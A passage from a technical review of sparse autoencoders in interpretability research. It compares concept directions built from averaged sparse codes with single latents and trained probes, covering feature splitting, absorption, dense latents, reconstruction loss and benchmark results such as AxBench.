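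Recurrence and per-input sparsity together imply a form of concept sparsity. If latent $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of the positive examples, the $p_i$ sum to the average number of active latents per positive example. If that average is 50, at most 100 latents can fire on half or more of the positive examples.

### The cost of spreading a concept over several latents

Suppose each positive example activates exactly one of $m$ latents, always with the value $a$, and all $m$ are equally common. The mean code then has the value $a/m$ on each of the $m$ latents, so its length is $\sqrt{m}\cdot a/m = a/\sqrt{m}$. An example has length $a$, and its dot product with the mean is $a \cdot a/m$. The cosine is therefore

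$$\frac{a^2/m}{a \cdot a/\sqrt{m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which is 1 for one latent, 0.71 for two, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for sixteen.

If some latents are more common than others, examples of the rarer subtypes score lower. An example that activates latent $i$ has a cosine of $p_i / \sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$ with the mean. For three subtypes that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the positives, the cosines are 0.95, 0.27 and 0.14, so only examples of the most common subtype would pass a threshold of 0.5.

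Without noise, the AUROC is still 1 despite a low cosine, because a negative that activates none of the $m$ latents scores 0. Noise can lower it. Suppose that in a small sample an irrelevant latent fires 10 percentage points more often on positives than on negatives, also with the value $a$. Its entry in $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ is $0.1a$. If no negative activates the concept's latents, each of them has an entry of $a/m$, which is $0.5a$ for two latents but only about $0.06a$ for sixteen. With sixteen, a negative whose only active latent is the irrelevant one scores higher than a positive whose only active latent belongs to the concept.

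If every positive also activates a single general latent for the concept with the value $a$, the cosine for $m = 16$ rises from 0.25 to $\sqrt{(1 + 1/16)/2} \approx 0.73$. Whether an SAE has such a latent, and whether it fires on all the positives, depends on feature splitting and a related effect called absorption.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting often appears as SAEs get wider, when a broad latent gives way to several narrower ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the output of two text-embedding models and followed concepts from one width to the next. One of the concepts was "begins with a". The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning on which a latent fires:

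| SAE width | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 108 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1457 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | 1794 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 413 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 183 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.78 |

In the narrow SAE, one latent covers all four beginnings, and nearly every example would have a cosine of 1 with the mean if no other latents fired. In the wider SAE, the mean code on the four latents is about (0.49, 0.22, 0.22, 0.20) if the four beginnings are equally common and every firing counts as 1. An "ah" input that activates only the general latent has a cosine of 0.80 with this mean, while an "ab" input that activates only latent 1794 has a cosine of 0.36.

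The same table shows absorption. Latent 1457 is still a general latent for "a", since it fires on every "ah" input, but it fires on only 24% of the "ab" inputs. Most "ab" inputs activate the more specific latent 1794 instead. Activating both would use two of the 32 activations that the TopK rule allows, and latent 1794's decoder direction can also carry the general information.

In language models, absorption can spread over many latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examines a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 4,000 latents, 40 of them active per token. The SAE's latent for "s near the start of the token" fails to fire on 682 tokens that begin with S. On 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" fires instead. The absorbing latents mostly respond to single words or stems, often with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".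 Each accounts for about 1% of a general latent's misses, but together they account for 50% to 71%. An average over examples gives each of these latents a tiny entry, so absorbed examples still score low.

In the TopK SAEs, the general latent usually has a positive value before the TopK cut on the inputs it misses, but $k$ other latents have larger values. Averaging the values from before the cut would recover some of this signal but make the code much denser. Choosing an SAE with a higher L0 also helps. The probability that a general latent fired when the specific one fired rose with L0, from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99, although at the highest L0 the general latents also fired on many unrelated tokens.

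Peng and his co-authors argue that splitting should eventually reverse as SAEs get wider, although it is commonly thought to get steadily worse. Under their assumptions, which include the linear representation hypothesis, a wider SAE recovers the same basic features of the network as a narrower one, plus less common ones, and a wide enough SAE recovers both a general feature and its subtypes. Their measurements partly support this. F1 for "begins with a" fell at middle widths and rose again at the largest ones. It did not fall at all when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so too tight a limit on active latents may cause much of the splitting. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every wider SAE. These experiments used whole-text embeddings, and activations inside a language model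 may behave differently.

A narrow SAE, by contrast, merges concepts that should be separate. In a 4,096-latent SAE, one latent fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers films. In the widest SAE, different latents fire on these topics. A direction for "electrical equipment" built in the narrow SAE would therefore partly match texts about the films.

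### How many latents a concept needs

The most systematic count comes from the same geometric study, which used two labelled datasets. Imagenette has photographs in ten classes, embedded with the image model DINOv3. The Yelp dataset has sentences from reviews labelled with one to five stars, embedded with an OpenAI model. The researchers trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with 2 to 128 times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions. For each of the 15 concepts, they ranked the latents by F1 and joined the top $N$ with a logical "and", so that an input counts as positive only if all $N$ latents fire. They tried every $N$ up to 20.

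In ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best F1 with more than one latent. Five latents raised F1 for "tench", a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768, and three raised F1 for one-star reviews from 0.541 to 0.590. Across ReLU and TopK SAEs, however, 12 of the 15 concepts had their best F1 with a single TopK latent.

The difference follows from the shape of the region in which a latent fires. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If a concept is surrounded by other concepts, no single boundary can isolate it, but several together can. In two-dimensional test data with such a concept, seven ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.405 to 0.887. A TopK latent fires only where its value is also among the $k$ largest, so competing latents add more boundaries. Whether a single TopK latent fires therefore depends on the weights of many other latents, which makes it more complex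 than it looks.

The best number of latents to combine, $N$, also depended on how many were active per input (L0). In very sparse SAEs, adding latents to the conjunction lowered F1, because different latents covered different parts of the concept and few examples activated all of them. At intermediate sparsity, F1 rose at first and then fell. In dense SAEs, where each latent fires on many inputs, F1 rose slowly as many latents were added. The correlation between L0 and the best $N$ was between 0.76 and 0.82.

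The cosine rule can imitate a conjunction, even though it compares each input with an average. Suppose two latents fire on every positive example with the value 1. The mean code is then (1, 1), so an input that activates both latents has a cosine of 1, and an input that activates only one has a cosine of 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, an input must activate both latents to be classified as positive, while with a threshold of 0.5, either is enough. The lower threshold is better when the concept is split, because each positive then activates only one of the two latents. The conjunctions that improved F1 are evidence of recurrence, because they work only if several latents fire together on most of the positives. The very sparse SAEs are closer to the split case, where a positive that activates one of $m$ latents has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

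Even a latent that scores well on its own may track a neighbouring concept. In 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers looked for the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with a given letter. Its firings closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

### Latents that fire on a large share of inputs

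Many SAEs contain latents that fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. These latents can have larger entries in a concept's mean code than latents specific to the concept. For example, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens with an average value of 5 when active has an entry of 2 in the mean code of almost any concept, while a concept-specific latent that fires on half of the positive examples with a value of 2 has an entry of 1.

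In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents are a by-product of training. When they removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, the new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations themselves. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two non-negative latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative.

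Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Of those they could explain, some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, some separate content words from function words, and some, in the last layer, promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

Subtracting $\mu^-$ cancels a dense latent only on average. A latent that is 5 on 40% of examples and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 2.4$. Even if the latent is unrelated to the concept, the difference between its means over 20 positives and 20 negatives has a standard deviation of about 0.77, nearly as large as the concept latent's entry of 1. With 500 of each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.15. Position latents may not cancel at all if the positives and negatives differ in length. Under maximum pooling, a dense latent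 is active in almost every text, so only the size of its activation can distinguish texts.

Another group of dense latents appears to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair of opposite latents in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model toward one latent of a pair and asked a second language model which latent's examples the output resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded most strongly, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents might still encode some abstract property that is hard to describe. But if they mark "the current topic", their average over texts has no stable meaning.

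An analyst can downweight dense latents using the rarity weights or standardization described earlier. Deleting them all is riskier, because dense latents encode some concepts, such as parts of speech.

### Very large activations

A few activations with very large norms can dominate an average. Suppose 99 examples have codes of length 1 that all point the same way, and one has a code of length 100 in a perpendicular direction. The mean has components 0.99 and 1.00, so its cosine similarity with the 99 typical codes is only 0.70. Scaling each code to length 1 before averaging raises that similarity to almost exactly 1. Under mean pooling, the same thing can happen within a text if one token's code is far larger than the others, so the scaling should come before pooling.

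Large norms also affect which latents exist. Sun and colleagues examined a small set of directions that hold much of the residual stream's norm but have little direct effect on the next token. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.4% of the SAE's latents had encoder weights noticeably aligned with these directions, but these latents made up 40% of the dense latents. One pair of them strongly tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token. Such latents could add a large component unrelated to topic to every mean code. Sun and colleagues did not build concept directions, so the size of this effect on classification is unknown.

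### Information lost in reconstruction

A concept can be missing from the code if the SAE fails to reconstruct it. Reconstruction is usually measured by explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports values of 0.85 at layer 12 and 0.89 at layer 19 for SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, trained on Gemma-2-2B. The remaining 11% to 15% of the variance is more than large enough to contain a concept's entire contribution. A property that is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs and shifts the activation by a distance $\delta$ contributes $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance. With $\delta = 2$ and a total variance of 100, that is 1% for a property of half the inputs and 0.004% for a property of one input in a thousand. A dense probe might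 detect either one perfectly, but preserving the rare one would barely reduce the SAE's training loss.

Synthetic data with known features shows the same bias toward common features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 present at a time and frequencies that varied by a factor of about 20,000. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

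These proportions depend heavily on the setup. In similar tests in 768 dimensions, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) found that several SAE designs recovered most of 3,072 equally common features. Recovery fell sharply when there were more features or their frequencies were very uneven. Real networks probably have many features with uneven frequencies, but nobody knows how closely either simulation resembles them.

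Part of the loss comes from the encoder, which estimates the code in a single pass. Choi and colleagues kept a trained ReLU SAE's decoder fixed and replaced the encoder's estimate with a search for the best sparse code for each input. With 3,072 features, the average correlation between estimated and true feature values rose from 0.83 to 0.98. When the decoder directions were wrong, the search made almost no difference.

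A concept without its own latent may still be detectable from a combination of other latents. In the geometric study, SAEs trained without pictures of tench could still partly detect them from latents learned on the other nine classes. Averaging can pick up such a combination without anyone searching for it, as long as the combination recurs across pictures.

### Changes between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same data with different random starting weights learn partly different latents. Choi and colleagues measured this for six SAE designs on two image models and two language models. They paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize the similarity of their decoder directions, then computed the average cosine between paired directions and the average correlation between paired latents' values. Averaged over the six designs, the cosine was about 0.71 and the correlation about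 0.57.

This does not directly reduce the accuracy of the mean-code method, because the method uses the same SAE for the labelled examples and the new inputs. But it means that a direction from one SAE is useless with another, and that the latents with the largest entries may change from run to run. An explanation such as "this classifier relies on latents for insults and threats" is therefore more convincing if it holds for several independently trained SAEs.

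Choi and colleagues also propose a training method, ConSDL, that makes runs agree more closely. It has no encoder. For each input it searches for the non-negative code that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

and then recomputes the non-zero values without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage. An extra term in the loss keeps latents that fire together from having nearly the same direction. Agreement between runs rose to 0.84 for the directions and 0.78 for the values. The search makes training slower, and the experiments covered only models with 768-dimensional activations.

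Greater consistency did not make the latents better at classification. With the single best latent, ConSDL had slightly higher average precision than the best SAE on the image model CLIP (0.52 against 0.49) and matched it on the language model Pythia-160M. With five latents, ConSDL did slightly worse than the best SAE on both models.

ConSDL also splits concepts more finely. A "golden retriever" latent in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponds to six latents in one four times as large, which respond to features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes. The split lowers an image's cosine with the mean less than the $1/\sqrt{m}$ formula suggests, because the six latents often fire on the same images. If $n$ of six equally common latents fire on an image with equal strength, its cosine with the mean is $\sqrt{n/6}$. For any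 two of the six, between 32% and 50% of the images that activate at least one activate both. If that overlap is 40% and the latents fire independently, each would fire on about 57% of retriever images, so a typical image would have a cosine of about 0.75 instead of the formula's 0.41.

### Changes between similar inputs

The active latents can also change a great deal when the input changes only a little. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow". If each latent stood for one property, the latents active on the word "shovel" should stay active and the adjective should add a few more. Instead, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar for models with 270 million to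 27 billion parameters. (A TopK SAE cannot pass this test, because a new latent can become active only if another drops out.)

The loss may matter less for cosine similarity than these percentages suggest, because weak and strong latents count equally in them. If the code (5, 4, 1, 1) loses its two weak latents, half of its latents are gone, but its cosine with the original code is still 0.98. If a code with four equally strong latents loses two, the cosine is 0.71. Bolik and colleagues found that among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% were close to their firing threshold on the noun, and few were strongly negative. Small shifts in the activation could switch such latents on and off.

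Bolik and colleagues also tested how well overlap between sets of active latents matches human categories. They used lists of words that psychologists had collected by category, such as "hawk" and "penguin" under "bird", with ratings of how typical each word is. They measured the similarity of two words by the cosine between their dense activations and, separately, by the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for either. They then clustered the words by each measure and compared the clusters with the human categories.

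Set overlap recovered the categories no better than dense cosine similarity, and in many settings its best score was lower. Set overlap was also essentially uncorrelated with the typicality ratings, which dense activations also reflect poorly. The comparison both replaces activations with codes and discards the latents' values, so it does not show how cosine similarity between codes would perform. Latents that fire on many inputs may also have inflated the overlap between unrelated words, because the test did not weight latents by rarity.

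### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

If individual latents are this unstable, the success of sparse probes needs an explanation. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of it depends on what the SAE has learned. They trained ordinary SAEs along with three versions whose learning they restricted:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
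- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, so training can change when a latent fires only by adjusting its threshold.

The probing tasks included professions, sentiment, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the researchers chose the latents whose mean values differed most between positives and negatives, which is also the quantity that the mean-code method uses, and fitted a linear probe to them. These are the accuracies for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B, where guessing gives 0.5:

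| SAE | Layer 12, one latent | Layer 12, five latents | Layer 19, one latent | Layer 19, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The restricted SAEs do strikingly well given their random parts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that they match the trained SAEs, which is fair for single latents at layer 12 but too strong for the table as a whole. With five latents at layer 19, the trained SAE is wrong 10% of the time and the restricted ones 18% to 19%. With a single latent, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons across all the models, layers and designs, even though each version had only three training runs.

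Picking the best of 73,728 latents can find a usable classifier by luck. If the latents were random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the best would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given concept direction. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 dimensions, the best random direction would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the concept direction within those dimensions.

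A classifier that uses all the latents does not even need luck. Take a ReLU encoder with random weights and no bias. As the number of latents grows, the cosine between the codes of two activations at an angle $\theta$ approaches

$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi},$$

with $\theta$ in radians. This falls steadily from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. Pairs of inputs therefore have the same order of similarity in code space as in activation space, although the encoder has learned nothing. A mean-code classifier built on such an encoder could work about as well as one that compares dense activations by their angles.

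High probing accuracy is evidence that the activations contain the concept and that the encoder preserved it, but only weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept as one of its latents. This matters little if the goal is only a working classifier, but a great deal if the classifier is explained by its largest latents.

Trained latents may still be more meaningful in ways that probing accuracy does not capture. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe latents and then predict from the descriptions where each latent would fire. Accuracy was 0.90 for trained BatchTopK SAEs and 0.88 for those with soft-frozen decoders, but only about 30% of latents with frozen encoders scored above 0.7. Training the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, therefore seems to matter for interpretation, even if the decoder directions stay close to random. The task also matters, since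 the trained SAE did far better than a random dictionary in Yang and colleagues' theorem-matching test.

Korznikov and colleagues tested probes on one or five latents, not on mean codes. Their frozen-encoder control would also be easy to run for a concept direction. One would build the direction once with the trained SAE and once with a frozen-encoder SAE of the same width and sparsity, and compare the two directions on held-out data. Any advantage of the trained SAE would be due to what its encoder learned.

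## How concept directions compare with single latents and trained classifiers

Published tests of the exact rule, which scores a new input by the cosine between its sparse code and a concept's mean code, are hard to find. The main comparisons test related methods. The closest is SAE-DiffMean, in which Zaigrajew and colleagues decode the difference of mean codes and score each new image by the dot product between the decoded vector and the image's dense activations. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) stays in code space and groups ImageNet images with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest mean code. But its means come from unlabelled clusters, and its evidence is a set of example images that look consistent rather than a measured accuracy. Yang and colleagues' matching experiments use cosine similarity between codes, but they compare items with each other rather than with a concept's mean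 code. Other studies train classifiers on codes or use single latents.

### Labels and computation

The alternatives differ in what they need the labels for and in how much work each new input takes:

| Classifier | Use of the labels | Fitting | Work per new activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, chosen by its description | None | None | One dot product and a threshold |
| One latent, chosen by labels | To rank the latents | Encode the examples and score every latent | One dot product and a threshold |
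| Mean-code direction | To form the groups | Encode the examples and average | The full encoder, then a cosine |
| Sparse probe | To fit the weights | Encode the examples and optimize | The encoder, then a weighted sum |
| Dense difference of means | To form the groups | Average the activations | One dot product |
| Dense probe | To fit the weights | Optimize | One dot product |

An activation of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, so applying a dense direction takes 2,304 multiplications per token. Encoding the same activation with a 16,384-latent SAE takes about 38 million, which is only about 2% of the roughly two billion multiplications the model performs per token. Training an SAE takes more computation, but is unnecessary if one has already been released for the model and layer.

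A single latent takes little compute only with some SAE designs. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the analyst can compute it from its own encoder weights, but TopK requires running the full encoder, as *AxBench* points out.

A latent chosen using labels must be tested on separate data. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) divide a million simulated detector events into five parts. They train the SAE on 75% of the events, look for candidate latents in another 7% and validate them on another 6%. They use the remaining events to check reconstruction and test interventions.

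### Detecting 500 concepts in text

*AxBench* is the largest of these comparisons on text. It covers two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from a public list of automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept has an SAE latent that supposedly matches it.

For each concept there are 144 training texts, half positive and half negative, and about 72 test texts. GPT-4o-mini writes the positives by answering an instruction in a way that brings in the concept. The negatives are the Gemma model's own ordinary answers to other instructions. The test set also contains hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a word related to the concept in a different sense. Every direction gives each token a score, and pooling turns these into one score for the text. (The paper's method section describes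 this pooling as a maximum and its results section as a mean.)

The table gives the mean AUROC over the concepts for some of the twelve methods:

| Classifier | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Dense trained probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
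| One latent, chosen by labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| One latent, chosen by its description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

Two more methods train a direction on the labels. ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduces, trains it for both detection and steering and averages 0.938. A supervised steering vector is trained only for steering and averages 0.912. Linear artificial tomography uses the main direction of variation among differences between randomly paired activations, and averages 0.712. Two methods that use gradients to attribute a classifier's output to individual tokens score below 0.5. The ranking changed little when the researchers added 3,600 negative examples per concept and compared F1 scores.

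The poor score of the described latents has a simple interpretation. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of positive texts and $q$ of negative ones, and that only firing counts. A positive text then beats a negative one with probability $p(1-q)$ and ties with it with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q).$$

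An AUROC of 0.695 corresponds to $p - q = 0.39$. A latent that never fires on negatives would reach this AUROC by firing on 39% of positives. The latent that does best on the training texts averages an AUROC of 0.917, which corresponds to $p - q = 0.83$. Choosing the latent by its performance on labeled training texts closes 90% of the gap between the described latent and the dense difference of means.

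Most of the shortfall thus comes from the difficulty of finding the right latent. The automatic descriptions are often inaccurate or too shallow, and *AxBench* attributes part of the SAEs' poor performance to them. Feature splitting and absorption would also lower $p$ for an accurately described latent, because other latents would fire on some of the positives. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs also don't match the activations, because the SAEs come from the base model and the activations from the instruction-tuned one.

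The recovery may be less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positives and Gemma wrote all the training negatives, so a latent that responds to GPT-4o-mini's style could be selected without tracking the concept. The dense methods and the word-count classifier could also rely on style. Only the hard negatives penalize this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. The word-count classifier does about as well as the best latent, so the words used must reveal many of these concepts, or the cues that accompany them.

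The difference of means and the trained probe are statistically indistinguishable on average. *AxBench* does not test why averaging does so well, but its design suggests some possible reasons. The probe is trained on individual tokens, and each token inherits the label of its text, so "the" counts as a positive example whenever it appears in a positive text. The probe therefore has to fit contradictory labels for nearly identical tokens. Averaging is less affected by this. If only a fraction $f$ of the tokens in positive texts carry the concept, and they shift the activation by $\delta$, the difference of means is $f\delta$ plus any other differences between the groups, so it still points approximately along $\delta$ if those other differences are small. The probe also has thousands of weights to fit from only 144 texts, and the word-count classifier already scores so high that a better method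 could not score much higher.

A mean-code direction uses the same labels as the dense difference of means, and it uses multiple latents rather than only the best one. It would probably score in the same range on this benchmark, but nobody has published that result.

### Concepts with many values

Most of the concepts in *AxBench* are narrow enough for a yes-or-no label. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) studies six broader concepts, each with many possible values (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years). It compares ten methods on four language models. Some find a single direction, while others find a flat subspace, a curve through the averages of ordered values, or a set of SAE latents.

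The benchmark measures steering instead of detection, so it has no AUROC. The researchers draw random points $s$ from a method's representation of a concept, replace the model's activation $h$ with $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha s$, and let the model continue a neutral prompt. A good representation of "animals" should produce only animals, and many different ones. For flat representations the points are

$$s = Lq + b,$$

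where the columns of $L$ are the directions, $q$ is a vector of random coefficients centred on zero, and $b$ is an offset.

Subspaces with an offset steered more reliably and covered more of each concept's values than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to the offset, which is the mean activation of the positive examples (the dense counterpart of $\mu^+$), rather than to the choice of directions. Curves did about as well as the best methods where they applied. No method consistently beat a prompt that asked for the concept.

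This is weak evidence against single directions or SAE latents. The benchmark sets the offset to zero for both, and $q$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of the samples drawn from a single direction point away from the concept. The SAE method selects the latents whose firing correlates best with the concept and uses their decoder directions as $L$. Giving the SAE method the same offset as the other methods would test those directions more fairly.

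Methods can also rank differently on detection than on steering. In *AxBench*, using labels to choose the latent raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 2. The trained probe matched the difference of means at detection, but its steering score was less than half as high (0.098 against 0.239).

### Directions built from codes and from activations

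Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the same methods on SAE codes and on activations. They used the final representations of three image models and trained a TopK SAE with 64 active latents on each. They computed each direction from up to 500 positive and 500 negative images. The table shows results for the model DINOv2 on 39 face attributes in the CelebA dataset and four imaging artifacts in the ISIC dataset of skin lesions. The last column gives the cosine similarity between a concept's direction and the most similar direction for another concept, averaged over the face attributes.

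| Direction | AUROC, faces | AUROC, skin lesions | Highest similarity to another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Dense logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Dense difference of means | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Difference of mean codes, decoded | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Difference of median codes, decoded | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Difference of mean codes after Bayat and colleagues' filter, decoded | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
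| Logistic regression on codes, decoded | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression on 16 selected latents, mapped back with the encoder | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The margins of error are about 0.03 for faces and around 0.1 for skin lesions, so only the larger differences in the skin-lesion column are meaningful. Two nonlinear classifiers also scored 0.88 and 0.91, so using linear classifiers did not lower the scores.

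Averaging codes gave almost the same result as averaging activations, as expected if the SAE's errors have similar averages in both groups. The benchmark also never encodes the new image. With $\Delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ and $v = W_{\text{dec}}\Delta$, its score is

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \Delta^\top K z + v \cdot e, \qquad K = W_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first term is the same for every image, so it does not affect the AUROC. Unlike the cosine rule, this score includes the overlap between decoder directions through $K$, adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, and does not divide by the length of $z$. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well cosine similarity between codes would work.

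Reconstruction error seems to matter for one artificial concept, the transparent watermark that ImageNet-W overlays on photographs. In tests with the image model SigLIP on two pairs of classes, the dense difference of means detected the watermark with F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.77, while the decoded difference of mean codes scored 0.86 and 0.63. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the SAE reconstructed the watermark poorly. The codes still held much of the information, since weighting each latent by its own AUROC and decoding the result gave F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.96.

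Averaging also produced less specific directions. The difference of means for one face attribute usually points almost the same way as the difference for some other attribute (the highest similarity averages 0.82). Confounding between attributes that occur together in the photographs would cause this. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the effect on detection by removing every other concept's direction from the images, one at a time. In the worst case, detection fell on average to 82% of its original AUROC with the dense difference of means and to 97% with the support vector machine. Averaging codes did not help, as detection fell to 81%.

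Training on dense activations improved the face AUROC by 0.05 over averaging. This agrees with Avidan and colleagues' finding that support vector machines beat class means on most models. Training on codes improved it by only 0.01, but the decoding step may have spoiled the comparison. A difference of mean codes is a difference between codes, so decoding it gives the corresponding difference between rebuilt activations. A trained weight vector $w$ has another role. It defines a score $w \cdot z$, and with ReLU or TopK, a small change in $x$ that leaves the same latents active changes the score along

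$$\sum_{i\,:\,z_i > 0} w_i\,(\text{row } i \text{ of } W_{\text{enc}}).$$

The encoder determines this direction, and $W_{\text{dec}}\,w$ can differ from it considerably. The method with 16 latents did slightly better, but it both uses encoder rows and used fewer latents, so it is unclear which difference caused the improvement.

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, also trained classifiers on SAE codes and decoded the weights, to test whether automatic graders of spoken English respond to irrelevant properties of a speaker, such as gender or first language. One grader applies the language model BERT to a transcript, and the other applies the speech model Whisper to audio and text. They trained linear classifiers at two layers of each grader, first on dense activations from 1,657 speakers and then on SAE codes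 of the same activations.

At three of the four layers, the dense classifier failed for more than half of the first languages by assigning nearly every speaker to one class. It succeeded for all of them only at the 2,048-dimensional input to Whisper's scoring layers. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) for gender was also highest there, at 85.0%, compared with 61.8% at Whisper's other layer and 57.4% and 51.8% at BERT's two layers. With SAE codes, this failure did not occur for any concept at any layer.

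Labroo and colleagues conclude that the sparse space makes concepts easier to separate, but they report no accuracies for the codes, and their dense accuracies come from the training speakers. The SAE for BERT's first layer expands 600 entries to 2,400 latents, which is more than the number of speakers. Without regularization, a linear classifier with that many inputs could fit almost any labels. The researchers did regularize theirs, but only a test on held-out speakers could show whether the improvement is real. The codes are also not very sparse, with 8% to 20% of the latents active.

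The decoded directions were less useful for the study's main purpose, which was to measure whether a grader's score depends on a concept. The researchers used the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the concept's direction and the gradient of the score, where a distance of 1 means no dependence. At BERT's 20-dimensional second layer, the distance for native speakers of Dutch was 0.52 with the dense direction and 0.92 with the decoded one. At Whisper's 2,048-dimensional layer, it was 0.96 with both. Labroo and colleagues attribute the loss of sensitivity to the SAE's training, which optimizes for accurate reconstruction and gives no special weight to whatever affects the score. Using decoder columns to map the classifier weights may also have contributed.

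### Favourable results for sparse features

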